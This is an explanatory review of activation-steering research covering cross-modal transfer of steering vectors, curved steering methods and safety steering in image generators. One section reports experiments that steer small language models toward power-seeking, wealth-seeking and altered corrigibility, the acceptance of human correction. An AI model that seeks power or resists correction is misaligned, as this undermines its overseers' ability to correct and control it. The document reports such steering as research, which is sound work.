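Other work had suggested that transfer of this kind would fail. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared image and text activations in several models, using 10,000 captioned pictures. In Chameleon, which Meta trained from scratch on both modalities, the median cosine similarity between the two was below 0.1 at every layer, so they were almost at right angles. In Emu3, the predecessor of Emu3.5, the similarity fell from about 0.2 to 0. The paper also grouped activations by proximity, and every group in these two models contained only text or only images.

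This sounds incompatible with a shared direction, but it isn't. Suppose that an activation has three numbers. The first is large for text, the second is large for images, and the third tracks happiness:

| | Sentence | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | (10, 0, 1) | (0, 10, 1) |
| Sad | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 10, −1) |

The happy sentence and the happy picture have a cosine similarity of 0.01. They are about 14 units apart, while the happy and sad pictures are 2 units apart, so any grouping by distance would separate text from images. But the vector from sad to happy is (0, 0, 2) in both columns, because subtracting one sentence's vector from another's removes whatever all sentences have in common, and the same is true for pictures.

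The activations that Zeng and colleagues measured in UniAR have roughly this layout. At the middle layers, the average happy picture was 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture. For the other concepts, the corresponding ratios ranged from 7 to 40. But the steering vectors from text and images often pointed in partly similar directions. In the next table, a cosine similarity beyond about ±0.03 is more than one would expect from random vectors:

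| Concept (UniAR, middle layers) | Cosine of the two vectors | Recovery on images | Recovery on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue/red | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Sad/happy | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Young/old | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Clean/dirty | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Peaceful/chaotic | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Far/near | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Small/large | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Left/right | −0.02 | 0.07 | Not meaningful |

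Concepts with more similar vectors tended to transfer better into UniAR's images (a rank correlation of 0.76 across concepts and depths, excluding left/right). The correlation was slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid, although their unreliable denominators may partly explain this. When Zeng and colleagues used the score of the text vector alone, the correlation became positive in both models but was not statistically significant.

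### Different vectors with the same effect

The rows for distance and size are hard to reconcile with one shared direction. The text and image vectors for distance were almost at right angles, yet each recovered at least 85% of the other's effect. The results were more extreme at the middle layers of Emu3.5, where the cosine similarities for size and distance were −0.02 and −0.01, but the text vectors had recoveries of 1.44 and 1.35 on images. Unstable image vectors can't explain this, because the vectors for both concepts were stable.

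Two vectors at right angles can have the same effect if later layers respond to both. For example, if a later layer sums two numbers in an activation, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) to them raises the sum equally, even though the vectors' cosine similarity is 0. A network could have one such direction that text usually produces and another that images usually produce, and respond to either one in both text and image tokens.

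Steering also works despite large errors in direction. When Zeng and colleagues averaged text vectors with random ones of the same length, the score on text fell only from 0.56 to 0.50, still above the 0.47 for image vectors. A vector from one modality can therefore have the right effect in the other even if the two don't share a single direction for the concept. In UniAR, the text and image directions for colour and emotion do overlap substantially, but in Emu3.5 most of the sharing seems to be in how the later layers respond.

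UniAR's overlap may also come partly from its vision encoder, which was already aligned with language. Text and image vectors could therefore have agreed to some extent before reaching the shared layers. A version of UniAR with pixel-based tokens and otherwise identical training would separate the encoder's effect from that of the shared layers.

### When an edit to text doesn't reach the picture

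Another way to test whether text and images share knowledge is to change a fact the model gives in text and then ask it for a picture. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,971 edits to three models in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* For example, they might change a few layers' weights so that the model completes a sentence about the colour of apples with "blue", then prompt it for a picture of an apple without mentioning colour. A vision-language model would then check whether the apple was blue.

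Edits to facts such as a person's occupation changed the text in up to 92% of cases, but the best overall success rate in images was 18.5%. BLIP3o-4B, which achieved that image rate, gave the new answer in text 76.3% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the steering results, mainly because of how the models are built. All three pair a language model with a separate diffusion transformer that draws the image. An edit to the language model has to carry over to the diffusion transformer to affect the image, much like a change in FLUX's text encoder. Gao and colleagues found that the signal weakened mostly before it reached the diffusion transformer. In Ovis-U1, the edit barely moved the average vector that the diffusion transformer received (a cosine distance of 0.018).

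The researchers first had Ovis-U1 write out information about the apple, then added this text to the prompt. The distance rose to 0.154, and the image success rate rose from 9.7% to 28.3%. The same procedure raised BLIP3o-4B's success rate only from 18.5% to 19.3%.

Part of the failure also has nothing to do with images, since just placing the edited object in an ordinary scene cut the success rate in text by about 70%. Many of these edits had changed the model's answer to a particular sentence but not its general representation of an apple. A steering vector doesn't need a particular sentence to take effect, because the researcher adds it directly to the tokens that make up the picture.

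Zeng and colleagues summarise a study by Wang and Li (2026), which steered unified models and reached a more negative conclusion than their own. Vectors from text transferred well to images, but vectors from images had little effect on text, even in autoregressive models. Wang and Li mainly studied BAGEL, which has separate weights and training objectives for generating language and images. They used short texts to compute both kinds of vector, and they measured the effect on text with fixed-answer questions instead of free writing. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Image vectors also transferred less well than text vectors at the middle layers of all three of Zeng and colleagues' models.

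Architecture matters for transfer in training as well as in steering. Kang and seven co-authors (2026) trained a capability on either image understanding or image generation and checked whether it improved in the other. The capability improved consistently in models with a fully shared transformer and a single visual encoder, but little or not at all in loosely coupled models. This fits the contrast between UniAR and the models that Gao and colleagues edited.

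Even in a fully shared transformer, some layers seem to be more shared than others. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that text and images pull the weights in conflicting directions during training, mostly in the first and last layers, and that the conflict eases in the middle, where activations are more abstract. Text vectors also steered images best at the middle layers in all three models, though the advantage was tiny in UniAR. Image vectors steered text best at early layers in UniAR and at late layers in the other two, which the pattern in *Uni-X* doesn't predict.

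### Separate circuits

A circuit is the small set of attention heads and neurons that a network needs for a task. If text and images relied on different circuits, a vector from text might have no effect on images. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits in three models that accept images and write text: Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and Gemma 3. They used matched tasks, such as counting the bananas in a picture and counting the word "banana" in a list. On average, the circuits for the image and text versions of a task shared only 18% of their components.

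They then swapped corresponding parts of the circuits between modalities. The part that processes the question and the part that produces the answer could each be swapped with little loss. Swapping the part that processes the picture or the list worked no better than using random components. Much of the circuitry is therefore separate but does the same job.

A common direction is still possible, because a steering vector is added to the running sum that every later component receives, and two different sets of neurons may both respond to it. The 18% figure measures component overlap, while steering depends on what the components do with their input. The study also can't show how circuits for drawing a happy face relate to circuits for writing about one, because these models don't generate images.

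### Do separate models converge?

Unified models share weights, so some common structure is unsurprising. Finding the same structure in a language model and an image model that had never been connected would be more surprising. Huh and colleagues predicted this in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as networks grow larger and learn from more data, they converge towards a common representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else.

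The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Take $n$ pictures with captions, run the pictures through a vision model and the captions through a language model, and find the $k$ closest pictures and the $k$ closest captions for each pair. The score is the average overlap:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\left|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)\right|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and three of the ten pictures nearest to a beach photo have captions among the ten nearest to that photo's caption, the photo's overlap is 0.3. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs and found that better language models had more overlap with vision models.

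Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with many more pictures. For the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the score at $k = 10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 picture-caption pairs, where chance is about 0.01, to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may pick the same car photo as the nearest neighbour because there are few other cars. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Agreement between models of the same modality persisted as the collection grew.

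The score stayed stable as the collection grew when $k$ remained one hundredth of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also found that the trend for more capable language models to overlap more with vision models had levelled off in recent models.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found partial support for that link. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3. On pictures with careful human-written descriptions, overlap rose with the language model's MMLU score (a correlation of 0.66). On a set with short synthetic captions, the correlation was 0.26. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the careful descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length wasn't the reason for the difference.

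With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality. About 100 dimensions captured most of the overlap, out of 1,536 to 5,120 in the language models' activations. But Herbst and colleagues went back to 1,024 pairs and $k = 10$, so their results concern the coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues accept, not the fine detail that Koepke and colleagues dispute.

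A third re-examination, by Gröger and colleagues, corrected similarity measures for the scores that unrelated networks can reach. Koepke and colleagues report that the correction removed most of the evidence for global convergence but left the overlap between neighbours. They argue that, when measured on about a thousand pairs, even this "local" overlap reflects broad categories.

### Why similar models may still need different vectors

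Even perfect overlap between neighbours wouldn't let anyone use a vector from one model in another. Suppose two models have activations of two numbers, and the second model's activations are the first's rotated by 90 degrees. All distances are the same, so the overlap is 1 for every $k$. But if happiness is (1, 0) in the first model, it is (0, 1) in the second, and adding (1, 0) there changes some other concept. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) makes the same point about training one algorithm twice on the same data. The vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, and only its relations to the other vectors will stay the same.

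Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks for different modalities share much of this relational structure, but reject the Platonic explanation. The structure might instead come from the algorithms, or from data that was all produced by people on Earth. For steering, the origin of the structure matters less than whether fitting a map can recover the rotation.

A map can match two sets of activations well and still give a useless steering vector, because similarity doesn't show which activations a model uses. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LLaVA-Next, a language model with an added image encoder. Text and image activations became more alike in deeper layers, but the model's descriptions stayed coherent when all image activations after layer 12 were set to zero, because the information had already moved from the image tokens to the text tokens.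 The activations were therefore most alike in layers where steering the image tokens had little effect.

Rajaram and colleagues also tried to change what LLaVA-Next described, for example by steering the image tokens from one ImageNet category to another. Vectors from images worked, especially in the early and middle layers, but vectors from the category names did no better than random ones.

In *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gan, Fu and colleagues had more success taking vectors from a text-only language model and adding them to a multimodal model built on that language model. In a post about the work, they describe showing PaliGemma2 a yellow-orange image and adding a text vector for "red" to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model called the image yellow-orange, then orange, then red. A counting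 vector raised Idefics3's accuracy on one set of images from 59.8% to 94.0%.

The two results are compatible. Gan and colleagues computed their counting vector from 20 sentences and searched for the best layer and strength on several hundred training examples. Rajaram and colleagues used single category names, which may give poor vectors. Colours and counting are also broader concepts than most ImageNet categories. Finally, adapting a language model to images leaves much of it in its original coordinates, which makes transfer much easier than between two unrelated models.

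The decisive experiment for unrelated models would be to take a vector from a language model, translate it with a fitted map, and add it to the image positions inside a separately trained denoiser. Poppi and colleagues came close to this with their safety directions, but their maps ended at the text encoder. The results on neighbours give some reason to expect that broad concepts would transfer. A difference of means averages over hundreds of examples, so it may need only the coarse structure that vision and language models share. The overlap collapsed at 15 million pairs, which suggests that a vector from text would work poorly for finer distinctions, such as one make of car against another.

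## Where do straight directions fail in each kind of model?

Most tests so far check whether steering made a concept more visible. When Zeng and colleagues steered age in text and images, for example, the judge only had to pick which of two outputs seemed older or younger. A vector can pass this test even if raising its strength makes the output jump straight from a child to an elderly person. A user who wants the person to look about 45 also needs the vector to produce intermediate ages.

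*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between "linearly identifiable" and "linearly traversable" concepts. A concept is identifiable if you can use directions to tell its values apart, and traversable if a straight path passes through its intermediate values in order. The theories of linear structure mostly deal with two-valued concepts such as male/female, which have few, if any, intermediate values.

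### Seven days on a circle

The best-known example in language models is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days in calendar order around a circle.

Suppose the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Each day lies in its own direction from the centre, so a classifier can easily identify it. But the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), while the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). If we add the first step to Thursday, we get (−1.28, 1.21), which is still closest to Thursday and has turned slightly towards Wednesday.

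A straight line from Monday to Thursday is correct at both ends, but its midpoint is (0.05, 0.22), near the centre of the circle and far from Tuesday and Wednesday. A single direction can't describe the circle, but Engels and colleagues point out that it is still linear in a broader sense because it lies in a flat plane.

Mistral and Llama also use the circle. With prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the activation from one day's position on the circle to another's and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 questions correctly and Llama answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered 8 correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing. A shape in the activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate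 with it.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week, then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line. The most probable answer moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday along the curve, but probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the line, which the researchers call "teleportation". They found the same for months, letters and ages. Across the four concepts, straight paths produced answers that were on average 2.8 times further from the model's normal answers than curved paths did.

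### Nothing between Monday and Tuesday

A smooth curve suggests that the points between two days also represent something, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues call the day and month representations "mostly discontinuous", but they also found that the representation of "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found seven separate states. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days.

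They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the circle. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as much as phrases about the weather did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute at most. Steering equally far in a direction outside the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Uncertainty didn't fill the gaps either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre.

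For weekdays, a user loses little by steering in a straight line instead of along the curve. There is no meaningful state between Monday and Tuesday, and once steering reaches the target day, the curve gives exactly the same shift as the difference between the two days' means. The user only needs a different vector for each pair of days.

Some concepts in text have intermediate values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that language models arrange colours and temperatures along curved shapes, and that the models' outputs change smoothly as activations move along these shapes.

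### Ageing and weather in FLUX

Intermediate values come up more often in image generators, since a person's age or the look of a sky can vary continuously. Butt and colleagues chose ten concepts and described each with five ordered attributes, such as preteen, teenage, young adult, middle-aged and elderly for age. They generated all five pictures from the same starting noise, changing only the attribute in the prompt, and compared what one block of FLUX.1-schnell added to the activations of the image patches.

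If the concepts were straight, the three middle attributes would lie on the line between the first and the last. The researchers measured how much of each attribute's displacement was off this line, from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). Every middle attribute scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7. The researchers interpret 0.7 as meaning that only 30% of the displacement lies along the line. If the score is a ratio of lengths, as its name ("residual norm") suggests, their reading overstates the bend. By Pythagoras, a displacement of length 1 that is 0.7 off the line goes 0.71 along it, so it is about 45 degrees from the line, which is still a large deviation.

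Their method, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. A function $e$ gives each activation $x$ a single number, $z = e(x)$, for its position along the concept. A second function, $\gamma$, turns a position into a point in activation space. KANSteer fits both functions so that differences along the curve match the differences between the activations for each pair of attributes:

$$\gamma(z_j) - \gamma(z_i) \approx x_j - x_i$$

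To steer by a strength $\alpha$, it moves that far along the curve and adds the resulting change:

$$x' = x + \gamma(z + \alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

Suppose a child, an adult and an elderly person have positions $z = 0$, 1 and 2 on the curve $\gamma(z) = (z, z^2)$, so their points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). Moving from child to adult adds (1, 1), but moving from adult to elderly adds (1, 3). A straight direction from child to elderly adds (1, 2) at each step, so it reaches (2, 4) but passes through (1, 2) instead of (1, 1). If the second coordinate were the number of wrinkles, the adult would have twice as many as they should.

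When the curve is straight, it has the form $\gamma(z) = c + zw$, and the change becomes

$$\gamma(z + \alpha) - \gamma(z) = \big(c + (z+\alpha)w\big) - \big(c + zw\big) = \alpha w$$

The position $z$ cancels, so every activation receives the same vector. This is ordinary steering with $w$ as the steering vector.

### How much the curve helps

On FLUX.1-schnell with one denoising step, replacing a straight direction with KANSteer's curve raised directional CLIP from 0.108 to 0.170. This score measures how closely the change in the picture matches the change in the prompt, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The distance from pictures that FLUX generates when prompted for the attributes directly (FID) fell from 47.9 to 28.6. The same curve also beat the straight direction on FLUX.1-schnell with four steps and on FLUX.1-dev, without refitting.

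These averages hide large differences between concepts. The table gives directional CLIP for the middle and last of the five attributes:

| Concept | Middle attribute | Straight | Curve | Last attribute | Straight | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Young adult | 0.056 | 0.084 | Elderly | 0.256 | 0.314 |
| Expression | Neutral | −0.010 | 0.093 | Laughing | 0.177 | 0.195 |
| Weather | Overcast | 0.209 | 0.281 | Black storm | 0.249 | 0.374 |
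| Season | Autumn | 0.155 | 0.098 | Deep winter | 0.194 | 0.303 |
| Hair curliness | Wavy | 0.124 | 0.209 | Coily | 0.139 | 0.283 |
| Hair length | Medium | 0.046 | 0.200 | Very long | 0.029 | 0.219 |
| Butterfly | Chrysalis | 0.031 | 0.054 | Butterfly | 0.012 | 0.108 |

Facial expression is the clearest case of a straight direction skipping an intermediate state. Between sobbing and laughing, the straight direction missed the neutral face but reached laughing almost as well as the curve did. For hair length and the butterfly, it also failed to reach the final state, so Butt and colleagues overstate the result when they write that both methods recover the endpoints. For autumn, the straight direction did better than the curve.

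The researchers chose the best-matching strength for each attribute, so badly spaced strengths can't explain the gap. But the main comparison leaves out the obvious compromise of using four straight vectors, one for each step between neighbouring attributes. The fitted curves also bend only moderately. A straight line captures about 75% of the variation along the curve for hair curliness, and 86% for expression. On new pictures, even the curve failed to explain 47% of the change in activations between attributes, compared with 62% for the line.

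The curve worked better than the line beyond the range of the training data. When the researchers fitted both methods to the first three attributes and steered towards all five, the directional CLIP score was 0.110 for the curve and 0.050 for the line. A curve fitted only to straight, slightly wavy and wavy hair could still produce curls.

Some of the bend may come from FLUX's text encoders. The model received the attributes as different phrases, and the encoders need not place "chrysalis" on the line between "caterpillar" and "butterfly". The experiment doesn't show how much of the bend arises this way. But KANSteer adds its vectors to the image patches, so the steering itself doesn't go through the prompt.

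### A car halfway between two places

An object's location in a picture is especially hard to change by moving activations along a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to escape a valley. They then moved the network's activation from one car position to another. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the activation followed a fitted curve, but when it followed a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to its destination. The average of the activations for two positions seems to represent a car partly in each place, rather than a car midway between them.

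Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances between the network's outputs correlated much better with distances along the curve (0.99) than with straight-line distances (0.06). But they calculated those "outputs" from the same activations, not from the predicted frames, so the blurred car is better evidence.

In a text-to-image generator, an ordinary steering vector also fails because it changes every patch in the same way, wherever it is in the image. KANSteer calculates a position on the curve for each patch, so it can treat hair and a wall differently. The study doesn't test how much of KANSteer's advantage comes from this.

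### Curved steering in language models

The closest counterpart in text is *Curveball Steering*, by Raval, Song and colleagues (2026). It uses polynomial kernels, which compare activations as if each list of numbers also contained products of those numbers, such as squares. A curve through the original lists can become straight in the longer ones. The method computes a difference of means in the longer lists, moves the activation along it, and converts the result back. It then restores whatever part of the original activation the conversion lost. A kernel of degree 1 adds no products, so the method becomes linear, much as KANSteer does when its curve is straight.

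The researchers tested two small language models. For the first four concepts in the table, the numbers are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour. For the other four, they are increases in a score out of 100 given by a language model judge. Corrigibility means accepting correction by humans.

| Concept | Phi-3.5-mini: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: curved | Llama-3.2-1B: straight | Llama-3.2-1B: curved |
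|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

On Llama, the straight direction beat the curved method on four of the eight concepts, by a wide margin for humour and rudeness, although Raval and colleagues write that the curved method "consistently outperforms" linear steering. The curved method's largest gain on Phi was for corrigibility, but on Llama it did slightly worse than the straight direction on that concept. So how much curvature matters must depend on the model as well as the concept, unless the straight direction did badly on Phi for another reason, such as the choice of layer.

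Unlike KANSteer's experiment, this one measures how far steering can push a behaviour. It doesn't check whether a moderate steering strength produces a moderately power-seeking answer, so it shows that straight directions are sometimes weak in text, but not that they skip intermediate states.

### The same concept in different contexts

A direction can also fail by changing from one context to another, as in the earlier example of the dirty kitchen and the dirty carpet. Sonthalia and colleagues tested for this in 46 vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector but don't generate images. For each of ten concepts, they paired similar images within one context, such as clean and dirty kitchens, and calculated the average difference between their vectors. They then checked whether differences from the same context or a different one pointed the same way as that average more than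 chance would predict.

Within one context, they found a consistent direction in 99.1% of tests. Across contexts, the overall figure was only 52.2%, and it varied a lot by concept:

| Change | Direction carries over to another context |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

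Age may do well because wrinkles look similar on faces and hands, the two contexts in that test, while three raised fingers and a handwritten 3 look almost nothing alike.

Directions carried over better in encoders trained on captions. The cleanliness direction failed to carry over in 11 of 12 pairs of contexts in a network trained on category labels, but in only one of 12 in CLIP. A caption can use the word "dirty" for both a kitchen and a carpet, which may help to connect them. Even in CLIP, directions from different contexts were only loosely aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.25, compared with 0.35 to 0.62 within a context. Nobody steered these networks, so it is unclear how closely directions must align for steering to work.

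Gupta and colleagues took thousands of web excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced that day with each of the other six. The language model's activations for the seven days shifted together from one excerpt to another, but their arrangement hardly changed, so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is about the same in a news report as in a notice about opening hours.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that steering worked more reliably when the differences between example pairs pointed in similar directions. So inconsistent directions cause problems in text as well. But the paper also found that vectors from seven types of prompt differed in direction and still worked about equally well, so one shared direction isn't always necessary.

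### When reaching the far end is enough

In many uses of steering, such as removing an elephant from a picture or stopping a language model from insulting people, only the end result matters. In the FLUX experiments, the straight direction achieved more than 80% of the curve's directional CLIP score at the last attribute for four of the ten concepts (human age, dog age, facial expression and phase of the moon).

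Directions also carry most of the information about many concepts in text. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, across seven language models and four datasets, classifiers did almost as well when all activations had the same length, but were close to guessing when given only the lengths. This helps to explain why a well-chosen vector so often works, though it is also compatible with curves, since the weekdays differ mainly in direction too.

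A straight vector can give gradual control if someone chooses the strengths carefully, as in Ekin and Gandelsman's smile sliders. Curved methods need more data. KANSteer used 800 starting noises with five attributes each, and Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations per dataset, whereas a few hundred sentences are often enough for a difference of means. Curveball steering also has to convert every new token's activation to the longer list and back.

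### Do the same concepts fail in text and images?

None of these studies traces the same ordered concept through both a language model and a text-to-image generator. Wurgaft and colleagues come closest, because they used one procedure on both text and video frames and found that steering along straight paths made the output jump in both. This is some evidence that curved steering transfers as a method, but the text concepts were weekdays, months, letters and ages, while the video concept was the position of a car.

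Age is the closest thing to a shared concept, but the results for the two models differ. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distances matched the differences between the model's answers less closely for age (a correlation of 0.36) than for any of the other three concepts. In FLUX, age was one of the concepts for which a straight direction worked best. This difference may have nothing to do with text and images, because "age" in Llama was the answer to a sum such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older", while in FLUX it was how old a man's face looked.

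Colour would make a fairer test. Language models arrange colours along a curved surface, and *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that models that take images as input arrange 100 hues in a warped ring, with the shades that people call green bunched together. In a unified multimodal model such as UniAR, researchers could fit one curve to sentences about hues and another to pictures of them, in the same activation space. They could then check whether the two curves bend in the same places, and whether moving a picture's colour from red to yellow along the text curve produces orange on the way.

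## Should a safety method tested on text be trusted on images, or the reverse?

If steering has made a language model less toxic, it is reasonable to try the same method on an image generator, since Activation Transport and MidSteer both work on each kind of model after refitting. It is riskier to skip some of the testing, because a method's strength and side effects can both change between text and images.

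In the most direct test, from March 2026, Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied two methods already used on language models, difference of means and Activation Transport, to the image generators Z-Image and Infinity. These methods often damaged harmless images, so the team also built a new one, Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT).

### Pairs that differ in one detail

The researchers needed pairs of prompts that differed in safety and little else. If all the unsafe prompts described dark alleys and all the safe ones described gardens, a steering vector would brighten pictures as well as make them safer. They had a language model write 2,300 pairs in 23 subcategories of sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content. In one pair, a person sets up a hydroponic system to grow lettuce in the safe prompt and marijuana in the unsafe one.

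They then used another language model to turn each prompt into a vector, and said they kept only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. (This filter can't have removed much. The paper gives 2,300 as the number of pairs both before and after it, and one of the printed examples scores 0.684.)

The researchers fitted the methods on nine tenths of the pairs and tested them on the remaining 230. Each subcategory covers ten situations, with ten pairs for each. Unless the researchers held out whole situations, most test prompts closely resemble training prompts, which makes the test easier than one with new kinds of requests.

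ShieldGemma 2, a classifier, labeled each image safe or unsafe. The researchers measured damage using the CLIP score on ordinary captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs.

### A map that can bend, and a gate

A single steering vector fails if different kinds of unsafe content have to move in different directions. Chrabąszcz and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points at the corners of a square. Two opposite corners must move inwards and the other two outwards, so the average movement suits none of them.

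CAT replaces the fixed vector with a small neural network. It averages a layer's activations over all tokens or patches to get $\bar h$, calculates a shift from that average, and adds the same shift everywhere:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(\bar h)\,\big(T(\bar h) - \bar h\big)$$

Here $T$ is the learned map, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $g$ is a gate that equals 1 if the average looks unsafe and 0 otherwise. The network starts out making no change at all. Training then reduces

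$$\|s - T(u)\| + 0.5\,\|s - T(s)\|$$

where $u$ and $s$ are the averaged activations for the unsafe and the safe prompt of a pair. The left-hand term moves unsafe activations to their safe partners. The right-hand term penalises any change to activations that were safe already, so the map itself learns to leave harmless prompts alone.

The simplest gate is a box. It opens if every number in $\bar h$ lies within the range seen for unsafe prompts, which is the rule that Activation Transport uses. Chrabąszcz and colleagues add a gate shaped like an ellipse, based on the Mahalanobis distance:

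$$D^2 = (\bar h - \mu_u)^\top \Sigma_u^{-1} (\bar h - \mu_u)$$

where $\mu_u$ and $\Sigma_u$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the unsafe activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 on unsafe prompts. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both inside a box that runs from −2 to 2. But $D^2$ is 2.5 for the first and 22.5 for the second, because unsafe prompts rarely make one number high and the other low. With a limit of 6, which would include about 95% of unsafe prompts if they follow a bell curve, the gate opens only for (1.5, 1.5).

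### Results on Z-Image and Infinity

The table gives the configuration the researchers chose as best for each method. The trained affine map multiplies the activation by a full matrix, so it can rotate it as well as stretch it.

| Method | Z-Image: unsafe | Z-Image: CLIP score | Infinity: unsafe | Infinity: CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.91% | 0.35 | 31.74% | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 9.57% | 0.34 | 12.17% | 0.32 |
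| Activation Transport (Linear-AcT) | 2.61% | 0.22 | 2.61% | 0.16 |
| Trained affine map | 8.70% | 0.25 | 3.48% | 0.10 |
| CAT | 6.96% | 0.33 | 4.78% | 0.32 |

Linear-AcT has the lowest share of unsafe images, but only because it ruins so many pictures. Without a gate, it produced no unsafe images on Infinity, but its CLIP score was 0.07. Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe that output as essentially noise, which contains nothing for a safety classifier to flag.

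Their table doesn't quite support their conclusion that safety in image generators "cannot be resolved by traversing a single linear direction". Steering along a difference of means, which is a single linear direction, removed most of the unsafe images from both generators while the CLIP score fell by only 0.01. On Z-Image it left 22 unsafe images out of 230, against 16 for CAT, a gap that chance could easily produce. On Infinity the counts were 28 and 11, which is harder to attribute to chance. The difference of means also left a swastika in the middle of a spiderweb tattoo, so the images it misses can be serious.

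The researchers repeated the comparison with sexual content alone, to test whether one narrow category was simple enough for a straight direction. On Z-Image, a difference of means cut the share of unsafe images from 41.46% to 7.32% with a CLIP score of 0.34, and CAT cut it to 4.68% with a score of 0.33. On Infinity, CAT left half as many unsafe images as the difference of means (9.76% against 19.51%), but its CLIP score fell to 0.22 while the simpler method kept 0.32, which is the kind of loss CAT was designed to prevent. These percentages fit a test set of only about 41 prompts.

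The new elliptical gate didn't improve CAT's best results, which came with no gate on Z-Image and with the old box on Infinity. With the elliptical gate on Z-Image, every method left 34.78% of images unsafe, slightly more than with no steering, so the gate seems not to have turned steering on. This is likely because an activation in Z-Image has 3,840 numbers, while the training set has only about 2,000 unsafe prompts. An ellipse fitted to so few examples can be so tight that new unsafe prompts fall outside it.

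### Why did Activation Transport ruin the pictures?

In the original experiments, Linear-AcT added styles to images and removed pink elephants without this kind of collapse. The later study changed several things at once, including the generators, concepts and layers.

The choice of layers may explain some of Linear-AcT's damage, but it can't explain all of it. Rodríguez and colleagues avoided the last blocks of FLUX.1-schnell, where steering spoiled the images, whereas Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered the second half of both the text encoder and the image network. But they also applied the difference of means to the same half, and it did little damage. The two methods differ in Linear-AcT's slopes, so the slopes must be harmful, at least in combination with these layers.

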